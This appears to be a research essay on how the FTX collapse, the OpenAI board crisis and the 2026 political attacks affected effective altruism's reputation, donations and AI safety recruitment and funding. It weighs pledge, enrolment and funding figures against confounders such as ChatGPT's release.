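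Other measures showed no lasting decline. Attendance at the movement's London conference was higher in 2023 than in 2022. At 80,000 Hours, website visits, newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter.

### Whether FTX caused the fall

One commenter objected that high inflation and the slump in cryptocurrencies could also have cut donations. AnonymousEAForumAccount replied that donor numbers had kept growing until the month after FTX failed, even though Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022 and American inflation had been high since 2021. A crypto slump also can't easily explain why people spent less time on a forum. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, gave the economy more weight. Many of his largest donors had made their money in technology or finance, and large donations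 had been falling since early 2022.

A bigger problem is that the months before the collapse were abnormal. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with a large publicity campaign, and pledges tend to spike after such moments and then subside. An 80,000 Hours staff member argued in the comments on the compilation that a fall from such a peak was to be expected, and that many measures had only returned to their 2021 or early 2022 levels. The author replied that growth should taper off if it slows naturally, but this growth had stopped abruptly. The newsletter had grown steadily for more than two years before it began to shrink, so the book can't explain its reversal.

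Giving What We Can's later figures suggest that 70% was too high for 2023 as a whole. It recorded about 600 new pledges in 2023 and 900 in 2024, an annual rate it described as about 40% lower than in 2020–2022. That implies roughly 1,250 a year before the collapse, so pledges in 2023 were down by about half. The 70% came from a comparison with 2022 alone, using data that stopped before the giving season, when many people pledge.

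Several of the measures also overlap. The 80,000 Hours commenter noted that the newsletter gets many of its sign-ups through the website's introductory page, so part of the fall in sign-ups reflects the fall in visits to that page. Those visits may have been falling since February 2022, before FTX collapsed.

Many EA organisations, including CEA, cut back their promotion after the collapse. The board of Effective Ventures told Giving What We Can to pause its giving-season campaigns as part of the legal response to the crisis. Freeman reported that daily numbers of new pledgers and donors dropped sharply in mid-November, which is the best evidence in the dispute that the collapse had an effect. But the campaigns stopped at around the same time, so the data don't show how many people were put off by the scandal and how many would have pledged if they had seen an appeal.

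The bankruptcy almost certainly reduced participation in the movement, since the breaks in the data coincide with it and appear in too many places for the economy to explain them all. It is much less clear how much of the reduction came from a worse reputation, because lost FTX money and suspended campaigns would also have reduced participation. Freeman, who had the most detailed data, thought that FTX had done more damage than people in the movement recognised, but that the compilation overstated it.

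### Where the numbers stand now

Most of the measures have since improved. CEA reported in February 2026 that the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, after two years of moderate decline. At the most casual level, the number rose from 47,000 to 58,000. The newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers. Giving What We Can gained 1,080 new pledgers in 2025 (Klijnstra, 2026), 24% more than in 2024 according to its *2025 Impact evaluation*. It is aiming for about 1,500 in 2026, which would roughly equal its best year.

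| Measure | Before the collapse | 2023 | 2025 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 10% pledges | Roughly 1,250 a year in 2020–2022 | About 600 | 1,080 in 2025 |
| Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month | Growing again, to nearly 64,000 |
| EA Funds | More donors every month than a year earlier | 10–20% fewer donors than a year earlier | Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025; the other funds were in maintenance mode |
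| Forum users | Logged-in monthly users up 143% in a year | No growth in the year to August | 11,419 people logged in during 2025, up 1% |

If reduced outreach partly explains the fall, increased outreach should partly explain the recovery. CEA explained in *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, that it had deliberately given growth a low priority during 2024. It then made growth its main aim. It held nine of its smaller "summit" events in 2025 instead of three, launched the largest online event in its history and improved its emails to new subscribers. The extra summits would raise total attendance even if people's opinion of CEA had not improved. Giving What We Can likewise did not shift its strategy towards winning new pledges until early 2024.

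The forum may be the better gauge of unprompted interest. The number of users stayed flat after two years of decline, even though CEA more than halved the staff time it spent there. The movement seems to have stopped declining, and its renewed growth elsewhere seems to owe a good deal to deliberate effort. CEA's chief executive gave a similar assessment in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), writing that the public's view of the brand seemed to have "at least stabilized", but did not claim the main credit for it.

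### How pledges can fall while public opinion stays put

Giving What We Can depends on people who already know and like effective altruism telling their friends. Referrals from friends and family were its largest identifiable source of growth in 2024, according to its report *What we achieved together*. It loses few pledges when strangers think worse of EA, because most strangers have no opinion of it. Freeman observed after the collapse that its most engaged supporters, usually its best advocates, had become less willing to speak up for it, and he considered this a bigger problem than anything the general public knew. These supporters were also the people most likely to have followed the news about FTX.

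The membership surveys fit his account. If 38% of members feel less inclined to associate with EA publicly, and 31% later avoid the name, potential recruits who would have heard about the movement from them may never hear of it. A poll asking whether FTX changed people's views of effective altruism would not detect this effect, because these people's views would not have changed.

Large donors' reactions seem to have been similarly uneven. Fundraisers told West that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few others had given more to fill the gap, and most had hardly changed. West's best guess was that, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered, while fundraising for the community had suffered mildly or moderately. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from people with an interest in making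 fundraising sound healthy, but it suggests that a donor could keep supporting a cause while backing away from the movement's name.

Awareness is also concentrated where projects look for recruits and partners. The 13 students who mentioned FTX were 1.1% of everyone interviewed, which implies about 1,200 interviews. Around one in five of the students interviewed had therefore encountered effective altruism, compared with the 1–2% of adults who could explain it to Pulse. The two figures rest on different tests, so the true ratio is smaller than it appears. But Rethink Priorities also found higher awareness among people with more education and income, especially graduates of top universities. A good share of the people a project hopes to hire may therefore be familiar with the scandal, even though hardly any voters connect it with EA.

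### What a general survey cannot detect

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 Americans decide whether AI safety projects get university partners, meetings in Congress and experienced staff. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so about four in five random samples of 5,600 adults would include none of these people. To reach 100 of them by chance, a pollster would have to survey more than 2.5 million adults. If half of the 10,000 turned against effective altruism, national opinion would move by about 0.002 percentage points.

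Even the national results for people who know of EA rest on only 56 to 112 people, or one to two percent of 5,600 respondents. That is enough to detect a large difference between those who have heard of FTX and those who haven't, but far too few to draw conclusions about congressional staff or machine learning researchers.

West had heard that people who work in policy were unusually "spooked by FTX" and thought this plausible, but he suspected that EA members in policy jobs overestimated how much anyone else cared about the movement's dramas. A reader asked whether anyone had studied machine learning researchers, academics at leading universities or people in the San Francisco technology scene, and guessed that their opinion of EA might be much worse than that of its members or the public. West knew of no plans for such a study. Only a survey of these groups could settle the disagreement,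 preferably one with answers from before November 2022 for comparison.

Even with a better sample, Pulse would measure how people feel about EA, not whether they are willing to be publicly associated with it. A university administrator may like EA and still decline to put the university's name next to it. One forum user reported that friendly organisations had told the user's group outright that they did not want to be publicly associated with the group because of its EA branding.

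CEA has met the same reluctance in its own hiring. It wanted seven people in its communications team by the end of 2025 and had three, partly, it said, because damage to the EA brand, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous. One woman told a staff member that she had avoided applying for any job that would put EA on her résumé, though she later changed her mind and applied. A survey of attitudes would probably have counted her as a supporter even while she was avoiding those jobs.

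## Whether the damage reached AI safety projects

People can stop identifying with EA and keep working on AI safety, so EA's losses after FTX collapsed need not have harmed AI safety. AI safety projects report that their training programmes attract far more applicants than in 2023 and that the field employs more people than before the collapse. But these figures don't show how much faster the projects would have grown without the scandals.

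### The comparison an evaluator would want

A careful evaluator would compare AI safety projects that have visible ties to EA, such as EA funders or well-known EA members on the staff, with projects that do similar work but have few such ties, perhaps university laboratories. The evaluator would count applications to both groups for several rounds before and after a scandal, then compare the changes, a method economists call difference in differences.

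Suppose each group received 400 applications a year before the scandal. Afterwards, the EA-linked group received 600 and the other group 800. Applications to the EA-linked projects rose by 50%, but they would have reached 800 if they had kept pace with the other group. On these invented figures, the scandal left the EA-linked projects with a quarter fewer applications than they would otherwise have had.

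This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the scandal. The evaluator can test this by checking whether they grew at the same rate before it, but many AI safety programmes are too young for that. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, ran its first full-scale programme only months before FTX failed, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, started the same year.

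The comparison would also be misleading if the scandal affected the second group. If outsiders blamed all of AI safety for FTX, both groups would lose applicants and the measured effect would be too small. If applicants moved from EA-linked projects to others, the comparison would exaggerate the loss to the field.

To separate the effect of losing money from the effect of losing reputation, the evaluator would also divide each group by whether FTX had funded the project. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the Future Fund gave Lionel Levine of Cornell University $1.5 million for alignment research. A university laboratory could lose a grant like that without carrying EA's name, while a student EA group that never had an FTX grant could lose only its reputation. Nobody seems to have published this four-way comparison for AI safety, so the available evidence comes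 from separate series that each cover part of it.

### ChatGPT arrived 19 days later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Millions of people saw what AI could do, and some began to worry about where it was heading. Any yearly series that rises between 2022 and 2023 therefore combines the effects of the scandal and ChatGPT. Monthly figures would help only a little, since both effects probably built up over many months.

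Comparing AI safety with the rest of EA doesn't isolate FTX's effect, because ChatGPT gave people a new reason to take a course on AI safety but not to buy mosquito nets. AI safety could therefore grow while the rest of EA shrank, even if FTX had harmed both equally.

Surveys show that concern about AI rose, but they started too late to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, estimated that 59% of American adults would report more worry about AI in early 2025 than in April 2023. Their earliest survey was in April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release.

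AI safety's share of academic machine learning papers showed a similar rise. A language model classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, from its title and abstract. AI safety papers made up 1.0% of the total in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026.

Most of this growth came from researchers outside the field's own organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. ChatGPT may have made safety an ordinary research topic, but the pattern would look similar if researchers had taken up the topic while avoiding the community that first promoted it.

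### The money FTX took with it

The financial loss is easier to trace than the reputational one. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that $30 million was earmarked for the field. The $32 million excludes grants made after 1 August, because recipients had to return many of them, but it may include some grants that FTX never paid.

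In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, about $4.3 million. The Future Fund had given about two-fifths as much in half a year as these three gave in all of 2023. Its exact share of AI safety funding in 2022 would be less informative, because multi-year grants distort annual totals. For example, an $11 million Open Philanthropy grant to a research centre in Berkeley counts towards 2021, although it covers five years.

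Other donors made up for much of the loss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $24 million more across all its causes in 2023 than in 2022, an increase equal to three-quarters of the Future Fund's AI safety grants. But the Future Fund had intended to keep giving, so the field also lost future grants that had not yet been promised.

New money also came from the British government, which announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and from OpenAI, which announced $10 million in safety research grants that December. But the British money paid for a government team, so it did little to help community projects with budget shortfalls.

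MATS reported that a lack of funding limited how many people it could accept in summer 2023 and again the following winter. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* disagreed, arguing that a programme costing less than $1 million surely had enough money and that experienced mentors and leaders were scarcer. MATS was better placed to know its own budget, though it agreed that mentors' time was also a constraint. After many former fellows said they would have come for less, MATS cut stipends that winter from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more people.

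MATS did not say whether the shortage was related to FTX. The timing fits funders raising their bar after the collapse, but nothing in MATS's account suggests that they objected to its associations. The harm looks more financial than reputational. Fellows also rated funding as a bigger obstacle to an AI safety career at the end of the winter programme than at the start.

The shortage seems to have eased since. ARENA, a London programme that teaches engineering skills for AI safety, received a grant of about $318,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2024) and then one of about $1 million (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). BlueDot Impact raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and has raised $71 million in total, according to its *About us* page.

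Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. AI safety would get only part of this, and its funding would again depend on how well a few companies do.

### Applications and places

The number of people who apply to a programme is a better test of its reputation than the number it accepts. Anyone put off by its reputation can choose not to apply, whereas its budget and supply of mentors limit how many people it can accept. MATS grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to 60 a year later, but the number of mentors also rose, from 7 to 15.

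MATS had 461 applicants for summer 2023 and 429 for the following winter. Applications then rose to 1,184 for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. In summer 2026, 5.7% of applicants received an offer, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, compared with about 15% in 2023. MATS could therefore have lost most of its 2026 applicants and still filled every place.

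BlueDot Impact's enrollment rose even faster. A local EA group, EA Cambridge, ran an early version of its AI safety course for 168 people in 2021. BlueDot taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has now trained more than 10,000. Online courses can expand more easily than a fellowship, and BlueDot added courses in AI governance and biosecurity in 2023. It also grew mostly under a name that doesn't mention EA, so its growth doesn't show that a course with an EA label would have grown as much.

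ARENA received about 370 applications for 30 places in its January 2026 programme, compared with about 280 and 330 in the previous two rounds. It advertises mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety chat channels and a mailing list, so most of its applicants already know the field. The application figures are therefore little evidence of how a scandal affects newcomers, the people it would be most likely to deter.

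The AI safety field employed about 400 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 135 of the 1,100 worked at three government bodies, in Britain, the United States and the European Union, that did not exist in 2022. A 2022 projection put technical staff in 2025 at 484, but the later count was 620. The higher count makes a severe setback unlikely, though a more thorough search for organisations may explain part of the difference. Both the 2022 and 2025 counts miss many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

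| Year | MATS applications | BlueDot Impact participants | 80,000 Hours (2025): applications for career advice | Safety papers at the three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None at full scale | 168, in the EA Cambridge course | 2,193 | 31 |
| 2022 | No count; 31 fellows in summer | 400 | 5,663 | 48 |
| 2023 | 461 for summer, 429 for winter | 900 | 7,949 | 101 |
| 2024 | 1,184 for summer, 878 for winter | 3,500 | 9,444 | 370 |
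| 2025 | 1,454 for summer, 1,296 for winter | More than 5,000 in 2025 and 2026 together | No full-year count | 744 |
| 2026 | 2,210 for summer | Included above | No full-year count | 999, without NeurIPS |

### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is a useful case because it had close ties to both EA and FTX. It belonged to Effective Ventures, and Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of "earning to give," which it had once promoted. Even so, applications for its career advice rose by 40% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. Website visits rose from 4.6 million in 2022 to 6.6 million in 2024, and newsletter subscribers doubled to about 563,000.

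Advertising probably accounts for much of this growth. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years. It later concluded that the advertisements were not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. The extra applicants may therefore have been less suitable, on average, than those who used to find it through friends. Advice calls, which depend on staff time, fell slightly from 1,423 in 2022 to 1,317 in 2024.

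The collapse also disrupted 80,000 Hours in ways these numbers don't measure. Its chief executive, Howie Lempel, left during the crisis to run the British Effective Ventures charity, and 80,000 Hours had an interim leader throughout 2023. The organisation said the long period of temporary arrangements made ambitious plans harder. This disruption came from sharing a parent organisation with FTX's grantees, and it would have happened even if no user had thought less of 80,000 Hours.

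### University groups

Many people first encounter EA or AI safety at university. In *How Well Are University Groups Doing Post-FTX?*, Leong (February 2024) asked organisers how their groups had fared. James Herbert of EA Netherlands replied that about 291 people had completed introductory EA courses at Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a drop of 27%. Organisers had told him that there was far less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety programmes.

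The Dutch figures exclude AI safety courses, so a student who chose one instead of the EA course would count as a loss to EA but might be a gain for AI safety. Students might have made that choice because FTX had made them wary of EA, or because they had just used ChatGPT and wanted to learn about AI. Organisers' impressions aren't enough to distinguish the two motives.

The year 2022 was also an unusually strong baseline. According to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, EA Netherlands hired two full-time organisers that year, and the number of university groups rose from 1 to 13. Course completions, including those from national and online courses, rose from 45 in 2021 to 402 in 2022, then fell to 298 in 2023 and 190 in 2024. The steepest percentage fall came in the second year after FTX collapsed, when the effect of a one-off shock should have been fading. New Dutch pledges to give 10%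 of income fell only from 40 to 36 in 2023, then rose to 56.

There is less evidence from other countries. Leong said that groups in Sydney had struggled, largely because students attended campus less after the pandemic. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* reported that participation in CEA's online courses was generally lower in 2023 than in 2022. CEA had meanwhile restricted its support programme for university groups to new groups, so the programme's participation figures from before and after the collapse can't be compared.

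Groups that do keep records would learn more from who left than from the total. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* argues that a rise in newsletter cancellations suggests existing readers have become disillusioned, while a fall in sign-ups may only mean less money for outreach. Student groups could likewise distinguish members who quit from students who never heard of the group.

### How large a loss could growth hide?

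The number of people who could plausibly have applied without a scandal sets a rough limit on how many it deterred. For example, if a scandal deterred half of all applicants, applications would have been twice as high without it.

80,000 Hours received 7,949 applications for advice in 2023. If FTX deterred a quarter of the people who would otherwise have applied, there would have been about 10,600 applications without it, an 87% rise on 2022. That is plausible because applications had grown by 158% the year before. If FTX deterred half, applications would have nearly tripled without it, which is harder to believe but difficult to dismiss given ChatGPT and a large advertising budget. The figures look reassuring, but they are compatible with a substantial loss.

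The OpenAI crisis is a cleaner test because no event like ChatGPT's release followed within weeks. Applications for the winter 2023–24 programme at MATS closed on 17 November 2023, the day OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The next programme attracted 1,184 applicants, up from 429. If the crisis deterred half of the potential applicants, the number would have risen more than fivefold in a single round without it. A loss that large seems very unlikely, but the crisis could easily have deterred one in ten.

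These figures rule out a collapse in recruitment or a lasting shortage of money across the field. They also make it unlikely that most potential recruits stayed away, but they don't rule out a moderate loss of applicants or a large loss among a small group such as senior academics.

Losing the strongest candidates would matter most. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional fellows. Its summer 2023 programme had 461 applicants, yet one mentor received no applications that met their standards. If a scandal drives away a few outstanding researchers, recruiting many more beginners may not make up for the loss.

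Some evidence suggests that experienced people kept applying. The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% for summer 2024 to 28% for winter 2025–26. It then apparently fell to 8% for summer 2026, but the education figures for that round add up to only 75%, so the drop may reflect missing answers. ARENA said that a large proportion of its latest cohort were mid-career software engineers. None of these figures predates FTX's collapse, so they can show only that senior applicants didn't disappear.

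### Partners who keep their names away

Recruitment figures don't cover organisations that turn a project down. The clearest testimony about them is still from the forum user, who reported that friendly organisations avoided public association with the user's group, EA Netherlands. The user said the EA brand had become a major drawback with the people those organisations depend on. The user would not name the organisations, thought the problem was worse in the United States, and feared that reassuring surveys would convince people that EA had no reputational problem.

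One of the survey researchers agreed that EA had lost credibility with such organisations, but said this didn't make building the movement impossible, or less worthwhile than promoting its ideas under another label. Judging which is more worthwhile would require testing the alternatives. The testimony is also about a group with "EA" in its name. An AI safety project that only has an EA funder may meet less reluctance, or none.

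Some important partners have not been put off. The US government's National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute spoke at ARENA's latest programme. But these partners already work on AI and had their own reasons to take part. A university press office or a professional association has less to gain and may be more cautious.

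Although its numbers held up well, 80,000 Hours still saw some value in separating from Effective Ventures. When it left in April 2025, it said it expected more "legal, financial, and reputational independence", but did not say whether any partner had asked for this.

No survey of machine learning researchers or policy staff seems to have been published yet. A funder could ask each applicant which organisations have declined to work with it or asked to keep their names off joint work, then contact a few of those organisations in confidence. An organisation that gave the applicant a polite excuse might tell the funder the real reason.

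## The OpenAI board crisis and political attacks on AI safety groups

Politicians can cancel contracts, block appointments and open investigations, whereas a reluctant partner can only turn a project down. In November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, which gave politicians a second reason to distrust people linked to EA. Political attacks on AI safety groups followed and became much fiercer in 2026. Most of these attacks concern the groups' donors and ties to AI companies rather than FTX or OpenAI's board. Few of the groups have suffered losses that outsiders can document.

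### Why the board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from Microsoft and others, but the nonprofit's board kept control and was supposed to put safe development ahead of investors' returns. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo.

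Three days after the dismissal, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* described Toner's and McCauley's ties to EA. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, before joining Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, whose British charity was still the subject of the inquiry that followed FTX's bankruptcy.

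On Friday 17 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever removed Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* collected the conflicting explanations that followed. Sutskever told staff the next day that the removal was necessary to ensure OpenAI's technology benefited all of humanity, and some of them took this to mean the company was moving too fast. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then ruled out safety as a reason and blamed a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, also denied that the directors had acted over "any specific disagreement on safety".

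By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part. Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Later accounts mostly support the board's stated reason. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. OpenAI had commissioned the review and Altman was running the company again, so the summary is not a neutral source. But Toner's account, in a podcast interview that May, was also mainly about honesty. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. The directors therefore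 felt misled about safety, among other things, but neither account describes a plan to slow AI down.

### Three days to blame EA

Commentators had blamed effective altruism (EA) long before these accounts appeared. On the Monday morning after the dismissal, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared Altman's fall with Sam Bankman-Fried's and predicted that it would make EA even less popular, but admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down), the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Understanding AI assumed that the directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI.

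The vote doesn't fit the idea of an EA coup very well. Toner and McCauley held two of the six votes and needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo for a majority. By some accounts Sutskever led the effort to remove Altman, and Roberts could not tell whether he was part of the EA movement. Still, half of the directors who removed Altman had EA ties, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It was reasonable to ask about EA's influence, but not to assume the answer.

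The board said little about why it had acted, and Toner declined to comment. Outsiders who did not know the directors' reasons judged them by the movement they came from, much as Tirole's theory of collective reputation predicts. A Platformer columnist thought the directors had been right to worry about OpenAI's direction, but his impression in the first few days was that the affair had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks". The employees' letter is poor evidence of what the industry thought of AI safety, because staff had their jobs and shares to protect.

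### Horizon's fellows and RAND

Politico drew attention to EA's influence in Washington five weeks before the board crisis. Its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. The people they worked for included three senators leading on AI legislation and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries.

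Some critics saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Others objected to the fellows' presumed priorities. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

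Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

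These criticisms didn't depend on FTX, which the article mentioned only to identify the movement. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that the generally white and privileged backgrounds of EA's adherents also bothered some lawmakers, particularly Black lawmakers who worried about the harm existing AI does to marginalised communities.

The congressional offices mostly defended their fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired one full-time. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. The article repeated Stretton's 2023 quotation about conflicts of interest and said some fellows had worked on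 controls on chip exports to China, which many in EA support. Horizon said the host offices decided what its fellows worked on.

RAND, a policy institute that both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund have supported, faced a more formal challenge. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to its chief executive, Jason Matheny, about its role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which Cruz regarded as an attempt to control speech. He cited $16 million in funding from Open Philanthropy and Matheny's seats on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He also noted that McCauley, an adjunct at RAND and an "effective altruism advocate", had recently left OpenAI's board.

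Cruz cited McCauley's seat as evidence that RAND was close to large AI companies, but did not mention the attempt to remove Altman. He also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI in the letter, although most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. He gave RAND two weeks to supply documents, including a list of its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021. Matheny had said in an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, that political pressure was no worse than in the past. The interview took place in RAND's 75th anniversary year, before the letter. One reason he gave was that most of RAND's questions came from civil servants, who stay when administrations change.

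### Sacks's charge and the campaign of 2026

David Sacks made the broadest accusation in November 2025, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into reducing existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest.

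Bankman-Fried's share of this total is smaller than his fame suggests. His FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety, which would be about 3% of $1 billion, and it had closed three years before Sacks wrote.

Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show that donors caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and saw enormous potential in the technology.

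The attacks of 2026 began with Anthropic. In February, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use of its model, Pete Hegseth denounced its "effective altruism". He also announced that Anthropic could not do business with any organisation that does business with the US military, even outside defence contracts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

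The campaign widened in September, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" online, as Scribner reported. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind EA and AI safety "pretty dystopian".

A memo by a political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo accused EA of putting "shrimp over families" and of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a builder of the EA network. It also described his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, a former Open Philanthropy chief executive, as part of "the Anthropic knot".

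Conservative media went after the funders and their grantees:

- Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, targeted Coefficient Giving as it considered a $1 billion push on AI.
- Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of groups that warn about AI. The Tarbell Center, which runs fellowships for journalists, was among the subjects.
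- Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a premeditated campaign by political committees, philanthropies and research nonprofits.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) had already asked in May whether effective altruists were behind Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation led by a Trump supporter.

Congressional letters that year focused instead on alleged foreign influence. In July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) concentrated on organisations with alleged links to China and named no EA donor or AI safety group. In September two senior House Republicans made similar allegations about opponents of data centres and urged the tax authorities to look into the funding, according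 to *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). Such investigations could still affect AI safety groups, since the signatories of the July letter asked whether organisations that lobby on AI infrastructure or chip exports should register as foreign agents.

### What the attacks have cost

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, suffered the clearest loss. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models for the government. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026),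 and it appointed Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration. If the ties were the reason, this was reputational spillover from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon two months earlier. Neither report attributes his removal to FTX or OpenAI's board.

Anthropic has more to lose than any grantee, but it was a party to that quarrel, not a bystander. When some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials also advised against it, but the reason a senior official gave Axios was personal: "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

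Horizon's fellowship is still running after three years of hostile articles. In July 2026 it was recruiting fellows for Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, and had added a level for people with 12 or more years of experience, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). That August it was due to hold a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). These notices don't show how many offices still accept fellows, but the planned workshop suggests that at least some groups on the right will still work with Horizon.

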